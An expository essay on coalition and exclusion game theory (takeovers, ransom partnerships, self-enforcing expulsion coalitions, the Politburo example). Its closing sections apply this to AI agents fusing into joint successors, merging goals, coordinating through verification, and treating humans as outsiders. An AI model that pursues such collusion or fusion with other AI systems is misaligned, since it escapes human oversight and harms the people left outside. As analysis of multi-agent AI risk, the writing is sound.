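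The agents also have to see one another's replies. Rasmusen and colleagues find that if customers answer in turn without knowing the order or the earlier replies, the results are the same as if all the customers answered at once. When offers are private, whether divide and conquer succeeds may depend on what each customer believes about the offers to the others.

The organiser's power to make final offers matters too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the organiser or the agent makes the final offer in each meeting. If C is decisive, it can now expect 14.5, halfway between its loss of 9 and the organiser's gain of 20. If A refused, the organiser would have only 5.5 left after paying C, too little to compensate B, so the organiser would give up. A is therefore decisive even when the organiser gains 20. On average, A gets 10.88 for its signature, B gets 7.25, and the organiser keeps just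 under 2. C still loses 9 and gets nothing.

### Replying together

Rasmusen and colleagues expect exclusion to fail if customers can communicate easily, since they all prefer that everyone refuse. A seller can make communication harder with offers that expire before the customers have time to talk.

In the takeover example, a binding agreement to reply jointly changes the outcome as follows:

| Agents that reply jointly | Organiser gains 20 | Organiser gains 15 |
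|---|---|---|
| None | All three lose 9 each | A breaks even; B and C lose 9 each |
| A and B | A and B break even; C loses 9 | No takeover |
| All three | No takeover | No takeover |

A and B together lose 18 from a takeover, and the organiser can't get two signatures without at least one of them, so it has to pay the pair 18. It can afford this only if it gains 20. All three agents together would require 27.

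A promise to refuse is not enough if agents can break it. An organiser that gains 20 could offer A and B nearly 10 each to sign, leaving each almost 1 better off than if the takeover failed. C could prevent this by paying one of them a little over 2 to refuse, much less than the 9 it would lose. But C has to know about the offers and make its own deal before A and B sign.

### When each signature weakens the agents still free

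*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) gives a general account of one organiser dealing with many agents. If the organiser makes public offers, its profit is the total payoff of everyone involved minus the sum of the agents' fallbacks. It can gain from a wasteful contract that lowers those fallbacks by more than it lowers the total payoff.

Company takeovers illustrate both directions. If a buyer would loot a company, each shareholder who sells lowers the value of the shares that others keep, so shareholders accept low offers and too many sell. If the buyer would run the company better, each sale raises the value of the remaining shares, so shareholders tend to keep theirs and too few sell.

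An organiser can do even better if it can make each contract depend on how the other agents reply. It could ask A, B and C to pay nearly 9 each to be left alone, and to promise to sign for the takeover if anyone else refuses. An agent that refused alone would lose 9, so all three accept. The organiser collects nearly 27 without carrying out the takeover. Segal shows that such threats make the outcome efficient, but the agents are almost as badly off as if the takeover had happened.

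These threats are less plausible with many agents. Segal shows that if there are enough agents, and each has a small chance of being unable to reply, a single refusal hardly affects the outcome. The organiser can then no longer make each agent treat its own reply as decisive, and contracts become inefficient again.

In *Contracts and externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2006) studied agents whose fallback is higher when more of the others are still free. They ruled out coordination failure, so the agents don't sign merely because they are pessimistic about one another. In an earlier version of the paper, Genicot and Ray (2003) found that the organiser first makes good offers to several agents at once, then approaches the others one at a time with much worse offers, close to the lowest fallback.

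An example shows why the terms drop so sharply. Suppose an organiser makes final offers to agents A, B and C in turn, and each contract is worth 4.5 to the organiser. A free agent gets 6 if all three are free, 4 if two are free, and 1 if it is the only one.

If A refused, B would demand 6 to sign and C would demand 4. The organiser would give up, because it would have to pay 10 for two contracts worth only 9. A can therefore hold out for 6. Once A has signed, a refusal by B would no longer stop the organiser, which would sign C for 4 and leave B with 1. B therefore accepts 1, and so does C. The organiser pays 8 for three contracts worth 13.5, while B and C each drop from 6 to 1. If each contract were worth 5.5 instead of 4.5, the organiser could afford to sign B and C without A, so A would also get only 1.

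Agents may be able to delay this outcome if the organiser can approach them repeatedly. Genicot and Ray found equilibria in which agents refuse for a time but eventually give in. More patient agents can hold out longer, but their payoff stays well below what they would get if they all remained free.

### Whom to approach first

When agents are interchangeable, the organiser has no reason to prefer one order over another. *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) analyses which of two agents to negotiate with first when they differ in bargaining power, measured by how often each makes the final offer. In the main model, an agent that fails to reach a deal is unaffected by the other's deal, and agents can't renegotiate.

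For example, suppose that a deal gives each agent a benefit of 10, plus or minus 4 if the other agent also makes a deal. The strong agent makes the final offer 80 per cent of the time and the weak one 20 per cent. The organiser can expect the following payoffs:

| Effect of one agent's deal on the other | Strong agent first | Weak agent first |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 8.56 | 6.16 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| +4 | 11.44 | 13.84 |

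The agent approached first anticipates the second deal. If that deal will help the first agent, the organiser can charge it for the benefit in advance, but only when the organiser makes the offer, so the organiser prefers to start with the weak agent. If the second deal will harm the first agent, the organiser has to compensate that agent whenever the organiser makes the offer. When the agent makes the offer, the organiser gets what it could earn from the other agent alone, which the harm doesn't reduce. The organiser therefore prefers to start with the strong agent.

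In this example, both deals always happen, so the order affects only how the total is divided. If the size of each deal can vary, the order also affects the total. The organiser gets only a share of the payoff from the second deal, so it doesn't fully account for that deal when negotiating the first. Its share is larger if the second agent is weak. Münster and Reisinger show that starting with the strong agent therefore produces the larger total, whether spillovers are positive or negative.

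The organiser chooses this order when spillovers are negative. When spillovers are positive, the organiser often starts with the weak agent to get a larger share of a smaller total. The lost value can be substantial. The negotiation scholars Sebenius and Lax similarly advise getting the "easy parties" on board first when each party benefits from the others' agreements.

Even without spillovers, an organiser with fewer places than applicants can threaten to leave agents out. In *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, Abreu and Manea (2023) studied a seller that chooses which buyer to bargain with next, while a coin toss decides who makes each offer. The same analysis applies to a coalition that admits late joiners one at a time, if the gain from each admission does not depend on who else joins.

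Let the gains be a₁, a₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. If the coalition has q places and more than q applicants, and everyone is patient, it earns the largest value of

(a₁ + … + aₗ₋₁)/2 + (aₗ₊₁ + … + a_(q+1)),

where l can be any whole number from 1 to q + 1. The applicants before l are too valuable to threaten and pay half their gain. The coalition plays the others against one another.

Suppose that admitting X, Y and Z would produce gains of 10, 8 and 6 respectively. If the coalition has three places, each applicant pays half its gain and the coalition earns 12. With two places, it can earn 14. For example, it can admit Z first and charge it nearly 6 by threatening to leave it out. It can then charge X nearly 8, because Y would pay that much for the remaining place. Y gets nothing, and the total gain falls from 24 to 16. With only one place, the coalition would earn 8.

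A coalition with room for all three may therefore commit to admitting only two. The commitment must be binding, because once two have joined, the coalition would gain by admitting the third. Abreu and Manea show that the coalition does best by committing to leave out exactly one applicant without specifying in advance which one. Limiting places doesn't always increase the coalition's earnings. If X's admission produced 30, the coalition would not risk losing X, and it would earn 21 with two places but 22 with three.

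### Paying to end a harmful partnership

An agent can also profit by harming an outsider and then charging it to stop. Gomes and Jehiel (2004), in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, show how the prospect of such payments leads agents to form wasteful partnerships.

Suppose A, B and C get 6 each while none of them has a partner. Any two can form a partnership that gives them 5 each and the outsider nothing, and it lasts until both partners agree to end it. A partnership of all three isn't possible. Any partnership leaves everyone worse off and reduces the total from 18 to 10.

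Suppose that A and B form one anyway. Ending it would produce 8 more, so C is willing to pay them to end it. If all three are equally likely to propose the terms, each can expect about a third of the 8, which would give A and B 7.67 each and C 2.67. A and B each lose 1 for a short time but gain 1.67 in the long run.

This assumes that the agents stay apart after C pays, but the next proposer forms another partnership because it can gain in the same way. C's payment brings only temporary relief, so C is willing to pay less. In an equilibrium with very patient agents and random proposers, partnerships form and dissolve in alternate rounds, and the total averages 14 instead of 18. Whenever a partnership forms, its members can expect 6.33 each from then on and the outsider 1.33. Before anyone knows who will be left out, each agent can expect 4.67, compared with 6 if they could all stay apart.

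Gomes and Jehiel found a similar problem in majority voting. One policy gives each of three legislators 1.6, while each of three other policies gives them 1.5, 1 and 0 in some order. All three prefer the first policy, and they stay with it if they are impatient. If they are patient, any two can gain by switching to a policy that hurts the third and waiting for the third to pay them to change it. If they are patient enough, they cycle among the three worse policies and never return to the first.

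Even an agent that can't join any partnership may profit from the threat of exclusion. In another of Gomes and Jehiel's examples, a fourth agent gets the same payoff however the others group themselves, but it sometimes gets to propose. Each of the others pays it to arrange a partnership that includes them, to avoid being left out.

Joint replies have a different effect here than in the takeover example. If an agent can offer contracts containing separate threats against anyone who refuses, it can collect payments without carrying out the threats, so the outcome is efficient. If the agents it approaches can coordinate their replies, they can all refuse and make the threats ineffective. Gomes and Jehiel show that an agent may then have to form a harmful partnership before it can demand payment.

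### Rules that prevent ransom

The cycle stops if the agents can reach an efficient state that no group can leave at a non-member's expense. To check for such a state, Gomes and Jehiel consider, for each agent, every sequence of moves that the others could make without that agent's consent. If none of these would leave that agent with a lower payoff than in the efficient state, patient agents eventually reach that state and stay there, wherever they start and however likely each agent is to propose.

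Without spillovers, an efficient state always meets this condition. The grand coalition also meets it if it produces the largest total and can't break up without everyone's consent. The ransom example fails the condition because A and B can form a partnership without asking C. If every partnership required the consent of all three, they would stay apart. Similarly, if the organiser in the takeover example needed all three signatures, it would have to pay 27, so it would give up.

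Returning the agents to the efficient state doesn't help if they can leave it again under the same rules. Gomes and Jehiel find that the starting point has no effect on what happens in the long run if agents are patient enough.

A binding promise not to make further side deals can also solve the problem. When C pays A and B to end their partnership, all three could agree not to form another without unanimous consent. Ray and Vohra compare this to a contract that prevents a departing employee from joining a rival firm. They question whether C could always enforce such a promise, because C may have no legal right to object to A and B's next agreement after releasing them from their existing obligations. If the promise expires, the agents can start forming harmful partnerships again.

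The timing of the promise affects how the agents divide the total. If they make it while they are still separate and no one pays anyone else, they keep 6 each. If they make it only after A and B have formed a partnership, it prevents any further ransom, but C still has to pay the first one. A and B then get 7.67 each and C gets 2.67, assuming all three are equally likely to propose the terms.

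## When a winning coalition turns on its own members

In the models so far, coalition members keep their agreements with one another. If nothing enforces those agreements, a coalition that has just beaten its rivals can split again, and the stronger part can take everything from the weaker. Before joining, an agent therefore has to consider whom its partners will turn on next.

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) worked out which coalitions survive under these conditions. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' powers. The final ruling coalition divides a prize of 1 among its members in proportion to their power. Any subgroup with more than a share α of its coalition's power can expel the rest, who get nothing and never return. The threshold α is at least 1/2, and exactly 1/2 is majority rule. After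 an expulsion, the remaining members can expel others in the same way.

The expulsions stop at a self-enforcing coalition, one from which no sufficiently strong subgroup both can and wants to expel the rest. More exactly, a coalition S is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group T that is itself self-enforcing and has

power of T > α × power of S.

The definition refers to itself, but only to smaller groups, so the calculation can start with the smallest:

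1. A single agent is self-enforcing.
2. For each larger group, in order of size, look at the subgroups with more than a share α of its power. If any of them is self-enforcing, the larger group is not. Otherwise it is.
3. If the group of all the agents is self-enforcing, everyone stays. If not, the final coalition is the one with the least total power among the self-enforcing subgroups that are strong enough to expel the rest.

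The third step follows from how the members divide the prize. Any two groups that each have more than half the power have at least one member in common. That member gets a larger share of the prize in the weaker group, and the stronger group can't act without that member.

Acemoglu and colleagues derived the same final coalition from a list of axioms, a game of successive expulsions, and a cooperative game, so their result depends less on the protocol than most of the earlier results do. But all three versions make the same assumptions about power and promises.

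### Protection by fear of being next

Under majority rule, two agents with unequal powers can't stay together, because the stronger one has a majority of their combined power and expels the other. This makes groups of three safer than pairs.

Suppose A has power 3, B has 4 and C has 5. A and B could expel C, since they have 7 against 5, but B would then expel A, so A refuses. In every other pair, the weaker partner has the same reason to refuse. C can't expel the other two alone, so all three stay and get shares of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42. If A and B trusted each other, they could expel C even though it is the strongest of the three. The order in which the three joined makes no difference.

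Now a fourth agent, D, arrives with power 10. D can't defeat the other three together, whose combined power is 12, but it outweighs any two of them. If two of them helped D expel the third, D would then expel them as well, so nobody helps D. But A, B and C can safely expel D, because they are self-enforcing without it. If all four had been sharing the prize in proportion to power, D's payoff would drop from 0.45 to 0. D now fails the starting-point test despite having the most power.

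With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest agent is left out instead. The agent with 10 is slightly weaker than the agents with 4 and 7 together, so those three form a self-enforcing coalition. The three weakest agents can't form a coalition against the strongest, because the one with 7 would outweigh the other two. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the strongest agent is left out unless it can win alone or is weak enough to fit into a smaller self-enforcing coalition.

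### Adding or losing one member

Under majority rule, adding one agent to a self-enforcing coalition always leads to an expulsion, except when there is an exact tie. If the newcomer has more power than all the existing members combined, it can expel them. If it has less, they can expel it without then risking expulsion by one another. But they may have a better option, as the following cases show. The founders are A, B and C, with powers of 3, 4 and 5.

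| Newcomer's power | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | The newcomer, A and B expel C |
| 10 | The founders expel the newcomer |
| 20 | The newcomer expels all the founders |
| Two newcomers, with 10 and 20 | Everyone stays |

In the first case, A, B and the newcomer together have 9 of the 14 units of power, and none of them outweighs the other two combined. A's share rises from 0.25 to 0.33 if C leaves, so A would rather remove C than the newcomer. C loses its place to a late joiner with less than half its power.

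In the last case, the agents have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Call the strongest one E. The other four have 22 against E's 20, but D won't help expel E because A, B and C would then expel D. Nobody will help E expel anyone either, because E has a majority in every smaller group that includes it. The five therefore stay together, but only as long as none of them disappears:

- If E disappears, A, B and C expel D.
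- If any of the other four disappears, E has a majority and expels everyone who is left.

A has only 3 of the 42 units of power, but D, B and C would all lose their places without it.

These results make it hard for a coalition to grow one member at a time. Suppose D and E would increase the prize enough for the founders to want them. Admitting either one alone leads to an expulsion, so the founders would have to admit both at once.

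### Group size and the expulsion threshold

If no two agents have exactly equal power, but their powers are so close that a larger group always outweighs a smaller one, size alone determines whether a group is self-enforcing. Under majority rule, a group of three is self-enforcing because one agent is too weak to expel the other two, and if two expelled the third, the stronger would then expel the weaker. In a group of four or five, any three members have a majority and can expel the rest. In a group of six, the strongest three can do the same because they have slightly more than half the power. Seven is the next self-enforcing size, since three agents no longer have a majority and groups of four, five and six are not self-enforcing.

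Each safe size is twice the previous one plus one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Among 14 nearly equal agents, seven expel the other seven, but if there were one more agent, all 15 would stay.

Groups of other sizes can hold together if their members differ greatly in power. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of four agents with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The strongest has just under half the total, and would have a majority if any of the others left. The other three can't unite against it, because once it was gone, the agent with 11 would outweigh the other two combined.

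Requiring more than a simple majority for an expulsion might seem to protect members, but it can have the opposite effect. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, the outcome changes repeatedly as the threshold rises:

| Share of power that expellers must exceed | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | Everyone stays |
| 57.5% | A and B expel C |
| 60% | B and C expel A |
| 65% | A and C expel B |
| 70% | B and C expel A |
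| 75% | Everyone stays |

Raising the threshold first protects the members of a pair from each other, which makes it safe for them to join against the third member. At 60 per cent, for example, C can't expel B from a pair because C has only 5 of their 9 units, or 56 per cent. B can therefore safely join C, and together they have 75 per cent of the power, enough to expel A. The threshold directly protects all three members only when it reaches 75 per cent.

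### Promises, disarmament and patience

A binding promise has a similar effect. When all three agents stay, A and B together get 0.58 of the prize. If they expelled C, they would share all of it, so both would gain if B could commit to giving A, say, 0.4. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their model with the political scientist William Riker's 1962 theory, which allows unrestricted side payments. In Riker's theory, the smallest winning coalition forms, which here is A and B. A permanent merger between A and B would also remove C's protection, because the merged agent would have 7 against C's 5.

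A's fear also depends on the rule that expelled agents never return. If A could call C back when B attacked, the risk of losing to A and C together might deter B, and A would then have less reason to protect C.

An agent that is too strong may be able to save itself by becoming weaker. In the group with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, suppose D destroys part of its power and keeps 4.5. A and B now prefer D to C as a partner because D is weaker, so the three expel C, and D gets 0.39 instead of nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as giving up one's guns, and Polborn and Polborn mention a 2019 paper by Fan that builds it into the model. Disarming works only if the others can see that the power is gone and that D can't get it back. C could respond by disarming too, so the agents might compete to be the weaker partner.

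These examples also assume that agents lose nothing by taking part in an expulsion. Even a small loss can protect an agent that the others have no reason to fear losing. A gains 0.11 from expelling D, the difference between 3/22 and 3/12. If each agent lost more than that by taking part, A would refuse, and B and C are too weak to expel D without A.

Looking ahead protects an agent only if its partners care enough about what they see. Suppose that the agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 divide a new prize of 1 in every round, and that a pair has one round to enjoy its gains before the stronger partner expels the weaker. A gets 1/4 in every round if it keeps the peace. If it helps B expel C, it gets 3/7 once and then nothing. With a discount factor of δ, permanent peace is worth (1/4)/(1 − δ) to A, so A prefers to attack if

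3/7 > (1/4)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ < 5/12.

The number 5/12 is C's share of the total power. The same calculation for the other pairs gives thresholds of 4/12 for expelling B and 3/12 for expelling A. Among short-sighted agents, the strongest member is in the most danger because expelling it frees the largest share of the prize.

### When wealth is power

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, winning a fight doesn't make anyone stronger. Jordan's cooperative model, in *Pillage and property* (2006), does not make this assumption. Any coalition can take whatever it wants from a less powerful one, without losses or any chance of failure, and what it takes may add to its power. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, argue that taking without losses makes sense when everyone knows who is stronger, because the weaker side then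 gives in without a fight, as merchant ships often surrender to pirates.

In the simplest version, an agent's power is its wealth. Agents who would gain from a change can impose it if they own more than those who would lose. Jordan's *Majority rule with dollar voting* had already shown that the only completely safe distributions are then those in which one agent owns everything or two agents own half each. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) gives a short proof. If an agent owns something but less than half, the others can combine to take its wealth. If an agent owns more than half but not everything, it can take the rest.

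More distributions are safe if the agents look ahead. Jordan found that the safe distributions are then those in which every agent has either nothing or one of the amounts 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose A has 1/2 while B and C have 1/4 each. If B stayed out, A could take C's wealth, which would give A 3/4 and let it take B's as well. B therefore sides with C, and together they have 1/2, just enough to stop A. A would gain nothing by helping B take all of C's wealth, and B cannot take it alone because B is no stronger than C. B protects C for the same reason that A protected C in the earlier example.

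Three equal agents are not safe in Jordan's model. If A, B and C each have 1/3, A and B can take C's share and split it equally, which leaves each with 1/2 and neither able to attack the other. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, three nearly equal agents are safe because a pair cannot remove the small difference in power between its members. If their powers were exactly equal, a pair could expel the third agent there too, and the safe sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, instead of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. An agent's fear of being next therefore depends on whether its partner will be stronger after the attack, and it disappears if the attackers can divide the proceeds so that they end up evenly matched.

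Results also depend on what gives a coalition power besides wealth. *Pillage and property* includes a version in which each member adds a fixed amount of strength. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) covers the case where the larger coalition always wins and wealth only breaks ties. With three agents, the stable outcomes then give two of them half each and the third nothing. Suppose A and B have half each, and C offers B 0.6 to help take A's share, leaving 0.4 for C. If B accepts, A and C can both gain by taking B's 0.6 and ending up with half each. B therefore refuses, because having more than half would make it the next target. C is left with nothing even though it can offer either of the others more than they have.

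In a third version, Jordan multiplies a measure of a coalition's size by a measure of its wealth and finds that no stable set exists. Rowat and Kerber point out that these models' predictions are sensitive to the definition of power, so anyone who claims that agents will protect one another has to specify where the agents' power comes from.

### When the stronger side can lose

Polborn and Polborn kept powers fixed but let the weaker side sometimes win. If attackers with combined power a fight defenders with combined power d, the attackers win with probability

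a^r/(a^r + d^r),

where r measures how reliably strength decides the result. The larger r is, the closer the model comes to certain victory for the stronger side. Polborn and Polborn also let an agent start a fight alone, after which the third agent can join either side or stay out.

With powers of 3, 4 and 5, both changes can remove the protection that the three agents had before:

| Situation | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | C's expected payoff |
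|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| r = 2; B and C attack A | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| r = 4; B attacks C, and A joins B | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

When r is 2, B and C defeat A with probability 0.9. B knows that C will then attack it, but B has a 0.39 chance of winning that fight. Its overall chance of taking the whole prize is therefore 0.35, slightly more than its peaceful share of 0.33. B refuses to join C against A only if r is above about 2.8, when its chance of beating C becomes too small.

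When r is 4, A would refuse if B proposed an attack on C, because A expects only 0.19 from it. But B can start the fight without asking. A then has to choose between joining B for 0.19, staying out for 0.15 and joining C for 0.11, so A joins B. This resembles go-it-alone power among states, since B ends the peace that A preferred and only then asks for A's help.

Polborn and Polborn conclude that groups of three are rarely stable. A stable group needs large differences in power between all three agents, and the outcome of a fight must depend on strength neither too much nor too little. However, they assume that an agent compares fighting with permanent peace. An agent that expects to be attacked if it waits would have another reason to strike first.

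### The Soviet Politburo as an illustration

Polborn and Polborn illustrate their model with the struggle that followed Lenin's death in 1924, when the seven members of the Politburo shared the leadership of the Soviet Union. Stalin first allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev to stop Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. In 1925 and 1926, Stalin joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to remove Zinoviev and Kamenev, while Trotsky stayed out of the fight. Trotsky lost power next, and in 1929 and 1930 Stalin removed Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky.

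This sequence could not happen in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because Zinoviev and Kamenev would have foreseen their own removal and refused to join the first alliance. Any expulsions would have happened in a single step. The version with uncertain fights fits better, because allies may accept the risk of a later betrayal for a chance of winning everything. But Stalin's allies may simply have misjudged his power. Polborn and Polborn note that few observers in 1924 would have picked him as the Politburo's most powerful member.

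This case doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody measured the seven men's powers before the outcome was known. If their powers had been nearly equal, all seven should have been safe under majority rule. With unequal powers, whether the group was self-enforcing depends on the exact values, and a historian who knows the outcome can choose values to match it.

Broader evidence shows that betrayal by insiders is common, but it doesn't test the recursion either. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. They also describe many authoritarian regimes as a balance between factions that can't defeat one another. Each faction might hold back because it fears being next, or because it would lose too much by fighting. In laboratory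 experiments on allies who later fight over the spoils, researchers can set each player's power and losses from fighting in advance.

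## What changes when the members are AI agents that can fuse

Stalin's allies had no way to bind him once their common rivals were gone, but two AI agents might be able to bind each other by fusing into a single successor. After an irrevocable fusion, neither partner can betray the other, because neither still exists as a separate agent. This can leave the agents outside the fusion worse off.

### The case for cheap mergers

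Dai started by comparing AIs to corporations, which can cooperate by trading or merging. Trading involves bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but brings lasting agency costs, which arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests. AIs that merge could avoid agency costs too, since the successor would have no interests apart from the agreed goal. The original AIs would only have to check the successor once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

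The handover need not be risky either. A and B can build the successor to serve only the first of them to hand over its resources, and to pursue the compromise once both have. Whoever goes first then loses nothing if the other backs out.

Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent. AIs that can't build a joint successor could rewrite their own goals to match, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that they did. That process might stop at two large blocs, because no third party would be left to check the last agreement.

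### Why they might fail to merge

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, an online discussion from 2023, lists several doubts about whether they would. If AIs have no explicit utility functions, averaging those functions may work no better for AIs than for people. Reading another AI's source code may be as uninformative as looking at a person's brain scan. An AI could run a copy of its partner to see how it behaves, but would struggle to contain that copy for the same reasons that people would. Even near-copies of one AI might not cooperate. Some replies point out that AIs could still negotiate over a jointly built successor, and that self-improving AIs may adopt explicit values to make coordination easier.

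*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents based on language models could make commitments to each other based on their values, instead of disclosing utility functions or source code. It leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

Agents can work together without trusting one another, but distrust affects the terms. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that AIs unsure of one another's intentions will hedge, as people do. They would share control only with partners they trust, and give others limited permissions and a small share of resources in return for their work. A late joiner might then work for the coalition without having a say in its goal.

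### How fusion removes an outsider's protection

This is an inference from the rules of Acemoglu and colleagues' expulsion game, not a result they proved. In the earlier example, members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 all stay under majority rule because the stronger member of any pair would expel the weaker. Suppose instead that any group can fuse irrevocably, and the successor divides the prize among its parents' goals in proportion to their power.

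| Who fuses | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

A and B each do best by fusing with the other. Their successor has 7 units of power against C's 5, so it expels C. Without fusion, A protected C only because A couldn't trust B. Fusion protects A from B, so A no longer has a reason to protect C.

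The same reasoning works for any number of agents. The group that fuses is the one with the least total power among those with a majority. Each of its members gets a larger share there than in any other winning group, so none of them will accept an offer from outside. Applied to the groups in the previous section, this gives:

| Powers | Who stays without fusion | Who fuses | Who is shut out after fusion |
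|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | Everyone | 3 and 4 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 10 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7 and 10 | 2 and 10 | 4 and 7 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | Everyone | 3, 4, 5 and 10 | 20 |

Fusion makes no difference in the second row, and in the third it saves the weakest agent, which the others would have expelled. So fusion doesn't always favour the same kind of agent, but it does remove any protection that depends on agents fearing they will be next.

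The parents don't have to be certain of each other. Suppose A thinks the fusion is genuine with probability q, and that otherwise B will expel A once C is gone. A agrees if

q × 3/7 > 3/12, which simplifies to q > 7/12.

A would therefore accept a risk of betrayal of up to 5/12, which equals C's share of the total power. Doubts about verification protect C only if they amount to a risk greater than 5/12.

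This result depends on the assumptions that shares follow power and that C adds nothing to the prize. If the agents can bargain over shares, C can offer A half the prize, and B can offer A slightly more. Whatever the division, some pair could do better on its own. The protocol then determines who is left out, as in the majority game, but any two agents can still fuse against the third. If C's help would raise the prize from 1 to 1.2, the successor would gain by making a deal with C. With fallbacks of 1 for the successor and 0 for C, the Nash split gives C 0.1, compared with the 0.5 it would get if all three shared 1.2 in proportion to power.

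### A late joiner's terms as a weight

When a late joiner enters a merger, its terms take the form of a weight in the successor's goal. This is easiest to see if every agent values each doubling of its resources equally. The successor then maximises

w_A ln x_A + w_B ln x_B + w_C ln x_C,

where the x's are the resources devoted to each goal and the weights add up to 1. The best plan gives each goal a fraction of the resources equal to its weight.

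In the earlier example, A and B merged before they admitted C and obtained a split of 6.5, 6.5 and 2. Agents with these values might reach a different split, but to carry out this one, the successor needs to give their goals weights of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13. A joint bargain would have given each goal 0.33. A and B start with 0.5 each, and admitting C at 0.13 scales both of them down to 0.43. Critch notes that the results on merging two agents extend to any number combined one after another, in any order. C's low weight therefore comes from its weak bargaining position, not from a limit imposed by the order of joining.

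A separate agent can ask for better terms if it becomes more useful later, but C can't because it no longer exists after the merger. If the successor's resources grow from 15 to 15,000, C's goal gets 2,000 of them instead of 5,000.

Critch also points out that an efficient machine can serve one party and completely ignore the other, so the weights alone don't guarantee that each party gets at least its fallback.

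### Why fixed weights can fail

The successor divides resources smoothly only if each extra unit contributes less to a goal than the last. If every unit contributes the same amount instead, moving one unit from A's goal to C's changes the weighted sum by w_C − w_A, whatever the current split. The successor therefore gives everything to the goal with the highest weight.

With weights of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13, C's goal gets nothing, and the successor is indifferent to how the 15 units are divided between A and B. If C's weight were slightly higher than the others, its goal would get all 15. No set of weights makes the successor choose 6.5, 6.5 and 2. C would be foolish to accept a weight even slightly below the others', although an agent with different values might accept the same weight.

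One proposed remedy is for the agents to bargain over a lottery. They draw one goal at random, with a 2/15 chance for C and 6.5/15 each for A and B, and build a successor that pursues only the winning goal. C can then expect 2 units, as agreed. But the losers would want to back out after the draw, so all three have to commit their resources beforehand. Critch instead suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the extreme policies no longer tie for best.

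Lotteries can also help when goals are all-or-nothing. In Dai's example, one AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. A successor that adds the two goals together will pursue whichever is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If the AIs know which goal that is, the AI with the other goal will refuse to merge. A coin toss gives each AI a chance of nearly one half of getting what it wants. The original AIs have to arrange the toss before handing over control, because the successor can't be relied on to toss the coin itself. An agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a random mixture of two outcomes to both of them.

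### How influence can shift after the merger

Parents with different beliefs face another problem. In a second example from Dai, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and an attempt costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Separately, each would try its own combination and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs would refuse to merge on those terms.

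Critch showed that an efficient successor has to judge each parent's interests by that parent's own beliefs and shift influence towards whichever parent better predicts what the successor observes. Each parent's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability that parent gave to those observations, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the robot's sensors will show a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure they will show a green one. An equal split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27. No fixed pair of weights would lead the robot to divide the cake this way. But if Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the robot sees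 red, the rule changes Alice's weight to 0.9 and Bob's to 0.1, so Alice gets the cake.

A late joiner's initial weight may therefore predict its eventual influence poorly. Suppose C joins with a weight of 0.2 while A and B have 0.4 each. If C gave the first observation a probability of 0.9 and A and B each gave it 0.3, C's weight rises to 0.43. A second observation with the same probabilities raises it to 0.69.

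The opposite can happen to a poorly informed agent that joins on equal terms. If C gives a probability of 0.6 to each of ten observations and the others give 0.8, its weight falls from 0.33 to less than 0.03. C accepted this rule because, by its own beliefs, it expected to gain from it. Critch assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. An agent that suspects its partners know more than it does should revise its beliefs before agreeing to a rule that amounts to a series of bets against them.

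### Humans as outsiders

People can't fuse with AIs in this way, so they are among the outsiders to whom merged agents may owe something. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson gave an optimistic answer to the question of what outsiders are owed. He argued that someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they respect property. Similarly, people who can no longer compete with robots could live on what they own, provided that the robots keep the peace with people through the same law that robots use among themselves.

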